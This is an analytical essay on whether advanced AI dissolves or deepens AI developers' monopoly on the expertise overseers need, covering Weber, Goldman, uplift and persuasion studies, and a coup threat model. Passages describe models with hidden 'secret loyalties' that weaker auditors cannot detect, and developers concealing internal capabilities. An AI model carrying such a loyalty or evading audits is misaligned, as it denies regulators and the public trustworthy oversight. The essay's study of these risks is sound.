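# Whether advanced AI dissolves or deepens its controllers' monopoly on expertise

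## Why overseeing a trustee takes expertise

A few organisations build and run the most capable AI systems, and most of the people affected by these systems cannot examine them. Governments, courts and boards of directors must still judge how well those organisations behave, as they judge banks, hospitals and aircraft makers. This takes knowledge, and the organisations being judged have most of the knowledge about AI. AI might ease this problem by giving outsiders the expertise they lack, or it might make the problem much worse.

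Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer's newest model is safe enough to release. The developer ran the safety tests on its own machines, with questions its staff wrote, and it supplies the report. The regulator employs two engineers, neither of whom has trained a model of that size. It looks for outside help, but every competent analyst works for the developer or consults for it. The regulator can approve or reject the release, but the only reasons it can give are the ones in the developer's report.

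Something similar has happened in aviation. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel describes how Boeing lobbied for decades for the privilege of certifying its own aircraft, while the Federal Aviation Administration grew more dependent on manufacturers' fees. In von Knebel's account, this arrangement contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because Boeing was in effect regulating itself, so critical faults went unnoticed. AI starts from a worse position, since von Knebel finds that the relevant expertise is almost entirely inside the regulated firms.

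A **trustee** is a company, board, agency or consortium that controls advanced AI and ought to use it for the benefit of others. An **overseer** is anyone whose task is to judge the trustee, whether a regulator, a court, a legislature, an outside evaluator or the public. An **expertise monopoly** exists when only the trustee and those it chooses can competently evaluate what it controls. Even a hundred consultants would not end the monopoly if the trustee chose all of them.

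The monopoly has three parts. **Know-how** is understanding how such a system works and what evidence about it means. **Access to facts** means being able to see the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its training data and the logs of what it has done. **The ability to run a credible evaluation** takes tools, computing power, time and enough independence that other people have reason to believe the result.

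*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) gives an example that shows all three at once. It quotes the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layman who wants to check a statement in astronomy. He has no access to an observatory. If he had one, he would not know how to use the instruments and might well ruin them. And if he did make an observation that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his. The last problem is easy to forget. An overseer might obtain both the model and the staff to test it, and still find that nobody, including the overseer, believes its result over the trustee's.

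A lack of know-how and a lack of facts also call for different remedies. The AI researcher David Krueger treated them as separate problems in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He said companies have the talent because investors' money lets them pay much higher salaries, and he did not expect any government to correct that soon. He also said that perhaps five years earlier, companies had published most of their research, which helped outsiders audit their systems, but that they now release very little. Independent experts would need to test the model and learn what data went into it, how the company trained it, what safeguards it has in deployment and how the company monitors its use. A legislature can order a company to disclose this information, but it has no similar power to make engineers work for less. Disclosure alone may not help much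 either. Von Knebel describes "information capture", in which firms overwhelm a regulator with complex material or hand over only a chosen part of it, and a regulator without know-how has no defence against either tactic.

### The master and the official

This difficulty long predates computers. In his early twentieth-century treatise *Economy and Society*, Max Weber argued that a political master always faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a people who could hold referendums and dismiss officials, a parliament that could bring down a government, a president, or an absolute king. Frederick the Great's angry decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

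Officials then increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber allowed that diplomacy, armies and competing firms have a real need for secrets, but he thought official secrecy went far beyond that. He noticed that officials fight hard against a parliament's attempts to gain expert knowledge through its own investigations, because they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore powerless.

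His remark about private business is even more worrying for anyone who regulates a company. He argues that only business interests know more than the bureaucracy, and only in their own field. An official doesn't suffer for an error in official statistics, whereas a miscalculation may put a firm out of business, and a secret is safer in a firm's books than in a government's files. So when a legislature sends a regulator to supervise an AI company, the regulator knows less about the business than the company does, and the legislature knows less than the regulator.

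Weber also recorded that rulers responded to this problem by forming councils in which experts kept one another in check. A constitutional king could often control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because he heard criticism from the public, while the absolute monarch knew only what his officials told him. Councils and public criticism both need experts who do not all answer to the same office. Weber also distinguished being indispensable from being powerful, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. By the same reasoning, a trustee with unmatched expertise might still be removable if there were rules for removing it and someone to take over.

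If the master is always an amateur, perhaps the experts should rule instead. The political scientist Robert Dahl took this possibility seriously. In a 1953 essay, excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it a plain fact that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) describes guardianship as rule by an elite that knows what the public good requires and has the virtue to pursue it. The idea runs from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's vanguard party. Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best case for guardianship, because few policies are as complex and none has such large potential consequences.

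Dahl replied that these decisions are moral as well as technical. Somebody has to settle whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether deterrence justifies risking one, when (if ever) to use the weapons, what to aim them at, and when it would be right to give in. These are moral questions that depend partly on technical estimates. In German war games of 1962, the players chose only military targets, yet their strikes would still have killed between 10 and 15 million people. Anyone who favours military targets on moral grounds needs to know that figure, but it does not settle what to do. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy had any special moral competence, and he thought their specialisation might even weaken it.

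This is a good answer to the question of who should decide, and it applies readily to AI. "Safe enough" combines an estimate of harm with a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and for whose benefit. A developer has no special standing to make that judgement. But the answer still leaves the estimate to the expert. Overseers who keep the moral decision for themselves but take every number from the trustee may find that the numbers determine the decision, so they need some way to tell whether to believe an expert.

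### How a layperson can judge an expert

In Hardwig's basic case, person A has evidence for a proposition and person B does not, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B may never have done the inquiry, may not be competent to do it, and may be unable to assess or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief can still be rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be.

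B can also check on A by asking another expert, C. This lengthens the chain of reliance, which is still sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence. Even if B asks the right questions, without help B will catch only the more obvious quacks. Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to people he acknowledges as experts. That advice is tolerable for a patient choosing a cardiologist, but an overseer who follows it comes close to giving up oversight, because in an expertise monopoly A chose every available C.

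Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice cannot share an expert's reasons but may have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman lists five sources of such grounds: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The list is meant for a novice with two rival experts, but the regulator in the opening example has only one. How useful are the five sources when that expert also owns the instruments?

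Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But the novice can still watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never rebuts hers, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that she knows more. AI researchers hope for something similar from **debate**, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate is one form of **scalable oversight**, which covers methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system.

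When the trustee owns the logs, a critic may fail to answer a point only because she has not seen them, and her silence looks like ignorance to a novice. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect coaching. AI makes this problem worse. Lange (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and give no accessible reasoning that might let a listener catch their failures. This description fits a system that only returns a diagnosis better than it fits a chatbot, which can hedge and write out its reasons at length. But fluent reasons are the kind of sign that Goldman told novices not to rely on.

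*Agreement.* Here Goldman's point is mathematical. Say that reviewer X approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones (the figures are invented). X's approval then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 90/30, or 3. If reviewer Y approves as well, the odds rise by a further factor:

P(Y approves, given that X approves and the model is safe) ÷ P(Y approves, given that X approves and the model is unsafe)

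If Y goes along with X's approval 80% of the time whether the model is safe or unsafe, the factor is 1 and Y's approval adds no evidence. If Y goes along 80% of the time when the model is safe but only 40% of the time when X has wrongly approved an unsafe one, the factor is 2. Starting from even odds, X's approval alone raises the probability that the model is safe to 75%. Y's approval leaves it at 75% in the first case and raises it to about 86% in the second. Goldman calls the first kind of Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Y can be one without always following X, as long as Y is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

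Reviewers who all use the trustee's test suite, or the trustee's AI, risk becoming reflectors without knowing it. They make mistakes on the same cases, which are called **correlated errors**. However, reviewers don't have to be completely separate from the trustee. Goldman counts a second expert's agreement as further evidence if she hears the first expert's reasons, thinks of objections the first never considered, and finds that they fail. An evaluator who works from the trustee's data could therefore add evidence if she does her own analysis.

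Ratings and credentials from other experts also rest on agreement, since experts certify newcomers for mastering the methods and facts they themselves think fundamental. American courts have relied on such agreement. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test admitted scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in its field, and general acceptance remains one of the criteria a judge may use. If a handful of companies employ most of the field, general acceptance comes to mean acceptance by those companies. Official panels carry a similar risk. Von Knebel notes that the European Union's expert group on AI guidelines had four ethicists among its 52 members, and that one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight".

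*Interests and biases.* This is one of the more accessible kinds of evidence, because a layperson can often find out who pays whom. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. (Some of the difference might come from companies sponsoring the more promising drugs.) A trustee's interest is already known, but Goldman's advice is to prefer the unbiased rival, and here there isn't one. An overseer who heavily discounts the developer's report has no other report to rely on. If the overseer turns to an AI system for a second view, the interest may be much harder to see, since whoever built the system could have given it a **secret loyalty**, a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests.

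Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best source of evidence. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly deserves to be believed. Weber had similarly observed that in elections, laymen can judge a candidate's expert qualifications only by experience, and so only after he has served.

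That delay is the weakness, because a new model has little record of its own. The trustee also keeps the log of past failures and near misses, and may decide which ones to disclose. Some claims, such as that a model would never turn on its users, may be possible to check only after the harm they were supposed to rule out has happened, as with the faults of the 737 MAX.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts themselves when those experts disagree. If they can't, Goldman was too optimistic about novices. Even if they can, his five kinds of evidence lose most of their value when there is no second, independent expert. Much of the debate about AI and oversight is about whether AI could be that expert.

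### What would count as dissolving or deepening the monopoly

An overseer who consults an AI system must then decide when to believe it. Lange proposes deferring to a reliable system by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system probably did not consider. These rules are sensible, but an overseer can apply them only with validation records, error reports, another authority to consult, or some knowledge of its own. An AI system's intelligence alone therefore does not remove the need for the three parts of expertise.

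The **capability gap** is the difference between the strongest AI the trustee can use and the strongest AI the overseer can use. The **access gap** is the difference between what the trustee knows about its systems and what the overseer is allowed to see. Neither gap by itself amounts to a monopoly on expertise. Goldman argues that being a human expert is partly a matter of knowing more than other people, but also requires meeting a threshold that doesn't depend on what they know. Similarly, an overseer needs to know enough to catch a false claim, which may be far less than the trustee knows. The limiting case is an **interactive proof**, a protocol in which a limited verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover and can reliably reject its false claims, so the prover has no monopoly on evaluation however much more capable it is.

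AI dissolves the monopoly, then, if it helps overseers detect false or mistaken claims about a trustee's systems that they would otherwise have missed, without raising so many false alarms that nobody listens. They must also be able to do this by means that the trustee neither selects nor controls. One might be an **open-weight model**, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it without permission. Another might be an **embedded evaluator**, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly an employee's access, as long as someone other than the developer picks her and she may report what she finds. All three parts of the monopoly have to weaken, at least enough for the question at hand. If overseers have an excellent AI assistant but can't see the logs, only the trustee has the facts, though the assistant may be enough for testing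 how a public chatbot answers its users.

AI deepens the monopoly if, as the trustee's systems improve, fewer independent parties can detect such errors, or if those that can still detect them come to depend on models, tests and records that the trustee supplies. This could happen even if every overseer learned more about AI. A regulator in 2030 might understand more about AI than any engineer did in 2020, yet be less able to tell whether the trustee's report is true.

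## The case that AI dissolves the monopoly

The hopeful view is that AI could lower the price of expertise. A regulator with two engineers is weak because good analysts are scarce and developers outbid it for them. If an AI system can do much of an analyst's work for the price of a subscription, much of that disadvantage disappears. A small agency could then use software to read everything a large firm files, rather than the sample its staff might read today. Because several companies sell such systems, the agency could ask rival products the same question and compare the answers. It would also only need to judge claims about advanced models, which ought to take less skill than building one, just as many people can check a finished crossword they could not have solved.

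### Old systems against new ones

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a modest version of this case. In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, he says he is confident only that AI can help by "more than zero". He points out that companies already use AI for safety work, such as monitoring for misuse and giving feedback while new models are trained, and that AI can help people spot flaws in another system's reasoning. OpenAI's security staff used ChatGPT to translate and summarise material from the accounts behind disinformation campaigns, so that a few people could get through a large dataset. The hopeful view needs small teams to be able to do this kind of analysis, but here a developer is using its own tools for its own purposes, and a regulator would need the same help to examine the developer.

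Brundage's second reason is that training an AI system costs much more than running it. By the time a developer finishes the first system of a new generation, there are already a great many copies of older ones, so "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". If training the new model cost $1 billion and an hour of review by an older model cost $2 (both figures are invented), one per cent of the training budget would buy five million hours of review, or about 2,500 working years. An overseer could spend all of that time on one narrow question, such as whether the new system deceives its testers, and could use an older model that specialises in that question.

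However, copies of one model make correlated errors. If the older model cannot recognise a certain kind of deception, it will probably keep missing it however long it checks. Brundage adds that this kind of checking needs a sizeable share of the world's computing power, which he does not assume it will get.

He also hopes that AI will help people make better decisions. He suggests a mediator AI that two parties could each examine with their own AI. It would then receive confidential information from both and suggest a compromise. He calls such uses speculative, since nobody treats them as urgent. He warns that a problem and its solution may lie in different domains. For example, better vaccine design does not stop an outbreak that spreads faster than people can distribute the vaccine. Oversight is similarly limited when the trustee doesn't share its logs.

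Ozzie Gooen goes further in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (2024), an essay for the effective altruism community. He wants AI to watch the people who run important organisations. Suppose a team of 20 must have a 99.99% chance of never taking a bribe or deliberately deceiving anyone. If the members fail independently, each can have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing. Gooen thinks human oversight could not achieve this but that well-designed AI systems might. Few leaders would accept surveillance around the clock, whereas engineers can build constant monitoring into an AI system from the start. He offers no measurements, so the 99.99% figure is an aspiration.

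His most useful idea is an AI watcher that would see private information and report only serious failures. Human evaluators would test the watcher without seeing the private material. If this worked, it would narrow the access gap without publishing a company's secrets. A trustee would then have fewer excuses for the needless secrecy that Weber described.

Gooen also describes how the tools might spread. Governments set strict standards that AI companies must meet before they may build more powerful systems, and the companies develop governance tools to meet them. Regulators and auditors adopt some of these tools and use them to revise the standards, and the cycle starts again. He recognises that companies might deceive themselves or others, so he wants independent auditors with strong technical expertise and an adversarial mandate. But those auditors need the expertise before the cycle begins,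 so the cycle can add to an overseer's competence but is less likely to create it.

Gooen responds to the worry that AI in government would be dangerous by pointing out that a restricted system can flag misconduct without having any executive power. He also argues that AI could make decisions more consistent and easier to follow, rather than making institutions too complex to understand. He takes overconfidence more seriously, and says that only experience will show whether the benefits outweigh it. A commenter objected that policymakers now depend on thousands of officials to inform them and carry out their decisions, and that this dependence may restrain them. Gooen replied that he wanted to assist existing institutions and might even want more people in government.

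It is hard to establish how much of this already happens. FinTech Global's *Regulators' AI tools face the accountability test* (2026) claims that several authorities already use AI to supervise AI in finance, but it names none of them and reports nothing that such a tool has found. It also draws on a post by Sherlocq, which sells a tool for tracking regulation. The article gives a reason to expect the practice, but no evidence that it works. It would be convincing if a small overseer used AI to find a fault that a better-resourced body had missed or concealed, and others then confirmed the fault.

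The article's argument is still sound, because software can review a million automated lending decisions, far too many for examiners to read. But a model that learns from past enforcement cases will concentrate on areas regulators have already examined. A fined firm is also entitled to know the basis for the fine, and a software flag alone will not survive an appeal. An opaque tool would give a regulator suspicions of its own, but the regulator would still need someone who could explain the grounds for them.

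### What AI has done for novices

Early workplace studies of generative AI seemed to support the hopeful view. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant for customer-support staff that had learned from the conversations of successful agents. The assistant passed on those agents' practices, and novices' productivity rose most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT narrowed the productivity gap among professional writers because the weaker ones gained more. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites a study of online sales staff in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones.

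The review also includes examples of AI widening gaps or doing harm. Management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. In another trial, entrepreneurs in Kenya received open-ended advice from AI and had to decide which parts to act on. *Verified, not generated* offers an explanation. AI helped weaker users catch up when it supplied expertise they lacked or when its output on the task was reliably good, but not when users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

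Overseers usually lack a large record of past successes on which to train an AI. A call centre can train an assistant on thousands of successful conversations, but there is no comparable stock of cases in which a regulator caught an AI developer in a false claim. It is also the regulator's job to decide what to accept.

The economist David Autor has a theory of when AI spreads expertise. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he recalls a similar promise from 2005, when the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely. Many people expected easy access to information to flatten hierarchies, but Autor says the opposite happened. Information is only an input to decisions, so when it became easy to get, the people who already knew how to make expert decisions gained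 most. By the same logic, if AI developers merely published more documents about their models, the few people able to interpret those documents might benefit most.

Autor thinks AI could differ from ordinary software, which follows explicit rules. Much expert judgement is tacit, meaning that experts can exercise it without being able to state the rules. AI learns from examples and can acquire some of this tacit knowledge, so it could help more people make decisions that now belong to doctors or lawyers. He limits the claim to people with suitable foundational training, much as a pneumatic nail gun saves a roofer time but can injure a hobbyist. For oversight, this means AI could help an agency whose staff already understand experiments and statistics more than a legislator who understands neither. Autor presents his thesis as an argument about what is possible rather than a forecast.

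It also matters which part of an evaluator's job AI takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) found that automation lowered wages and raised employment in occupations where it removed the expert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed the inexpert ones. If model evaluation follows the same pattern, AI that does the difficult analysis would let more people become evaluators, at salaries a regulator can pay. AI that only summarises documents would leave that analysis to a small group of people, and developers would keep outbidding the regulator for them.

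*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test of what AI does for novices. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

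The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, which is not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was also not significant in the full sample. The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight harm as well as a substantial benefit.

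This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models tested are also more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly, so the trial doesn't set an upper limit on how much current systems can help a novice.

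The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents for one task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or to decide what to ask next.

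A study of computer-based tasks, with models of roughly the same generation, gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set 57 novices to work on eight groups of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On four of the task sets the researchers could also compare them with experts, and the novices with AI did better on three. (The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question.)

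An overseer's work consists largely of reading documents, logs and code, so it is closer to the tasks in this study than to laboratory work. That favours the hopeful view. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI systems working alone often outperformed the novices who used them. An official might therefore do best to pass on what the AI says, in which case the quality of the agency's judgement would depend on which AI it chose.

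### Doing the work and judging it

All these results concern people doing a task, whereas an overseer has to judge somebody else's work, and a person can be good at one but not the other. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour for a data-science exercise that a large software company had used in hiring. The professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using a dataset with no record of who had left. The instructions included this fact.

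Participants therefore had to construct a stand-in for leaving. The agent's usual mistake was to build the stand-in from certain columns of the data and then use those same columns to predict it. Such a model can score 90% or more because it is only recovering the stand-in's definition, and it does not predict who will leave. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the exercise but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often divided up the problem and questioned its assumptions, and they finished less. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

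The study had 20 participants, so it can only suggest hypotheses, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The flaw still matters to overseers because a safety report could contain a similar one. A developer might train a model to show certain signs of good behaviour and then measure its safety by looking for those signs. The model would get an excellent score, and an AI assistant that summarised the report would repeat that score accurately.

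An overseer has an easier job than these participants in that she doesn't have to produce a finished product in half an hour and can concentrate on the three or four claims that matter. But she is also reading work by someone who wants it to pass, and she may be unable to rerun the analysis. None of these trials gave novices an AI assistant and asked them to find faults in an interested party's report. That experiment would test the hopeful view better than another measure of how much work novices can produce.

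Succeeding with AI also doesn't necessarily make a person more expert. In a 2023 trial of 69 young programming novices, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews, those given an AI coding tool did better by 1.67 standard deviations while they had it. On a test without the tool straight afterwards, they did no better than the others. In other cases the gains lasted. For example, a group that had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted orthopaedics exam. If an agency's competence depends entirely on a model, it loses that competence when the supplier withdraws or changes the model, and would again have only the expertise of its two engineers.

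### Experts may gain more

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that AI multiplies the abilities people already have. A researcher with deep knowledge uses it to speed up sophisticated work, while someone with little education uses it to get answers. Both benefit, but the gap between them may grow, because better models cost money and questioning a model well takes education. People with technical training can also adapt a model to their own purposes. Lund and Teel concede that AI also gives people of modest means access to legal, medical and financial knowledge that used to require a professional. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no data of their own.

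The workplace studies are evidence against any general rule that experts gain most, although Ma and colleagues cite other studies in which they did. But even if Lund and Teel are right, an overseer only has to know enough to catch a false claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overseer has a skill of 2, the trustee has a skill of 10, and catching a false claim takes a skill of 5. If AI triples both skills, the gap grows from 8 to 24, but the overseer now has a skill of 6 and can catch the false claim.

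This reply fails if claims get harder to check faster than overseers improve. The trustee also uses AI to build its systems and write its reports, and if catching a false claim now takes a skill of 15, the overseer is further from being able to catch one than before. This probably doesn't happen with a claim such as "the model refuses these 500 requests", since anyone with access can send the requests again, but it may well happen with a claim about what a model would do in situations nobody has tested.

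### Choosing which AI to believe

An overseer who cannot judge the trustee's experts may be no better at judging an AI system. Lange's rules for deference do not solve this, because he asks only how much weight to give an authority once somebody has recognised it, and expressly sets aside how people identify one. He holds that a reliable AI's answer should count as one reason among others, rather than replace a person's own reasons. He also thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. Narrow tools for reading medical images come close when they have been through rigorous clinical validation, but no equivalent validation exists for a general chatbot that advises a regulator on a developer's safety claims.

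Optimists reply that people can consult several AI systems from rival suppliers. Suppose two systems each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and they disagree on 18%. They agree on the other 82%, and those shared answers are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. For the price of a second subscription, a user therefore gets much more reliable answers on the questions where the systems agree.

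Now suppose they share many of their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and both are wrong on 6% of questions. They disagree on only 8%, which looks reassuring to the overseer, but when they agree they are wrong about 6.5% of the time. She sees fewer disagreements than before, yet has less reason to trust the answers they agree on. She can't tell the two situations apart from the number of disagreements alone. She also needs some questions with known answers.

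Disagreement can warn an overseer of a possible error, but she still has to decide the hardest questions herself. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes a related problem in medicine called "correlated uncertainty". When a diagnosis is uncertain for both a doctor and an AI, the doctor has trouble judging the AI's output and defers to it too much. The same could happen to an overseer, since she is likely to consult AI on the questions she is unsure about.

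She can still use a disagreement by asking each system what evidence would show the other to be wrong, and then demanding that evidence from the trustee. This turns the question of which system to believe into a narrower question of fact. More formal methods, such as debate and interactive proofs, rest on a similar idea. This works only if the overseer can get the evidence and at least one of the rival systems is good enough to identify what to ask for.

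### Arguing an overseer into error

A trustee can also use AI to argue its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat on a neutral topic.

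The human opponents included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead but did not remove it. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

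The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

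This undermines one of the more promising ways Goldman suggested for novices to judge two experts: watching them argue and noticing who answers the other's points. When a persuader makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, most go unanswered, regardless of who is right. Generating claims this quickly also makes "information capture" cheaper, because a company no longer needs a large staff to overwhelm a regulator with plausible material.

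The result may not apply to regulators. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, not officials examining technical evidence, and they had no adviser. The effect also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI, though this was still larger than the effect of the human persuaders. That fading offers less protection when an official signs an approval in the same week as the meeting.

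The same experiments suggest a defence. An overseer controls her own procedure, so she can cap the length of submissions, require a source for each claim and take time over her answer. An AI assistant could check every claim before anyone on her staff reads the argument, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test listeners who had such an assistant. They note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer rivals. But even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, they add, the companies that build them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An overseer runs this risk if she uses a developer's model to answer that developer's arguments.

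## The case that AI deepens the monopoly

The opposite view is that AI makes the expertise monopoly worse, because overseers can use only the AI that somebody will sell or give them. If developers keep their strongest systems for themselves, a regulator's tools will always be weaker than those of the company it regulates. As AI takes over the work of understanding AI, whoever has the best model will also be best placed to judge that model, and might eventually be the only one who can.

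### Exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might seize a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber attack, persuasion and strategy. No such AI existed when it was published, but the paper treats its arrival within five or ten years as a serious possibility. One danger it describes is exclusive access, in which a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. A coup is an extreme case, but people who cannot match a system may also be unable to assess it, which is also a problem for ordinary oversight.

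Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink. Training costs are rising fast while serving one more customer costs little, and industries with such costs tend towards monopoly. A government might merge the leading projects to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rival states. The first developer to automate AI research could also use the resulting better AI to speed up its research further and pull away from the rest. It could then protect its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors.

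Access may narrow inside the leading developer as well. In 2025, staff could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. Forethought expects that even employees may lose full access to the most dangerous capabilities. A chief executive could still demand access for himself, perhaps by arguing that it would make him more productive, and a head of state could demand it by citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either.

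Finally, auditors with weaker AI may fail to find a secret loyalty that a developer with stronger AI has hidden in its model. If one developer gets far enough ahead, it may become both the main supplier of AI for a country's military systems and "the only project with sufficient expertise to vet its AI". Its leaders might also hide how capable their systems are, since no rule at the time required a company to publish what its internal models could do.

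Forethought admits that detection methods will improve too, so auditors with weaker AI won't necessarily fail. One step can also happen without the others. An industry with five strong developers could still have chief executives with exclusive access, and a lone developer could still let a government test everything it builds. But the last step requires the trustee's AI to be much stronger than the auditors', and there are now data on part of that gap.

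### Experts who cannot resign

The monopoly could deepen in two ways without anyone planning a coup or even a deception. One is the loss of human insiders. An engineer who helped train a model can resign, join a regulator, advise a court or testify to a legislature. Even if she stays, her managers know that she might talk. To slip something improper into a major release, a company would have to get it past dozens of such people or persuade them to keep quiet.

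Automated research weakens this check. If AI agents write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, know-how once held by several hundred people moves into models that the trustee owns. Unlike employees, the models can't resign, and the trustee decides who may query them. The remaining staff would also have less to tell, because someone who supervises a thousand agents knows less about the details than someone who did the work. Even if a regulator could afford to hire a senior engineer from a leading company, she might have spent most of her time there approving summaries.

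Developers have ordinary reasons to replace their researchers with AI. Researchers are expensive, and if AI gets better than they are, they will slow the work down. A developer that keeps them on for scrutiny risks losing to one that doesn't. Anthropic already publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research its models lead, so outsiders can follow the change at one company, though only through the company's own figures.

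This might not happen quickly, and it might have some benefits. Automation can make each researcher so productive that a company hires more of them for a while. Developers could also assign some of their AI agents to audit the others. AI agents can leave logs of what they did that may be more complete than any employee's memory, so a court with the power to demand those logs might learn more from them than from a witness. However, a witness can volunteer something that nobody knew to ask about. Logs help only an overseer who has the right to see them and a way to find the important lines among millions.

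The other mechanism is delayed release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each used internally for months before their release. Some of that time goes on safety testing, which an overseer should want. But a company also has a commercial reason to wait, because selling access to a system that can speed up AI research would help rivals catch up. This reason becomes stronger as AI gets better at research, and some of the most important systems might never go on sale. Google's engineers already had an internal-only coding assistant in 2025, trained on the company's proprietary data.

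### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

An overseer who gets nothing from the trustee can still use open-weight models. Their lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, is usually measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, up from the three months it had found in October 2025.

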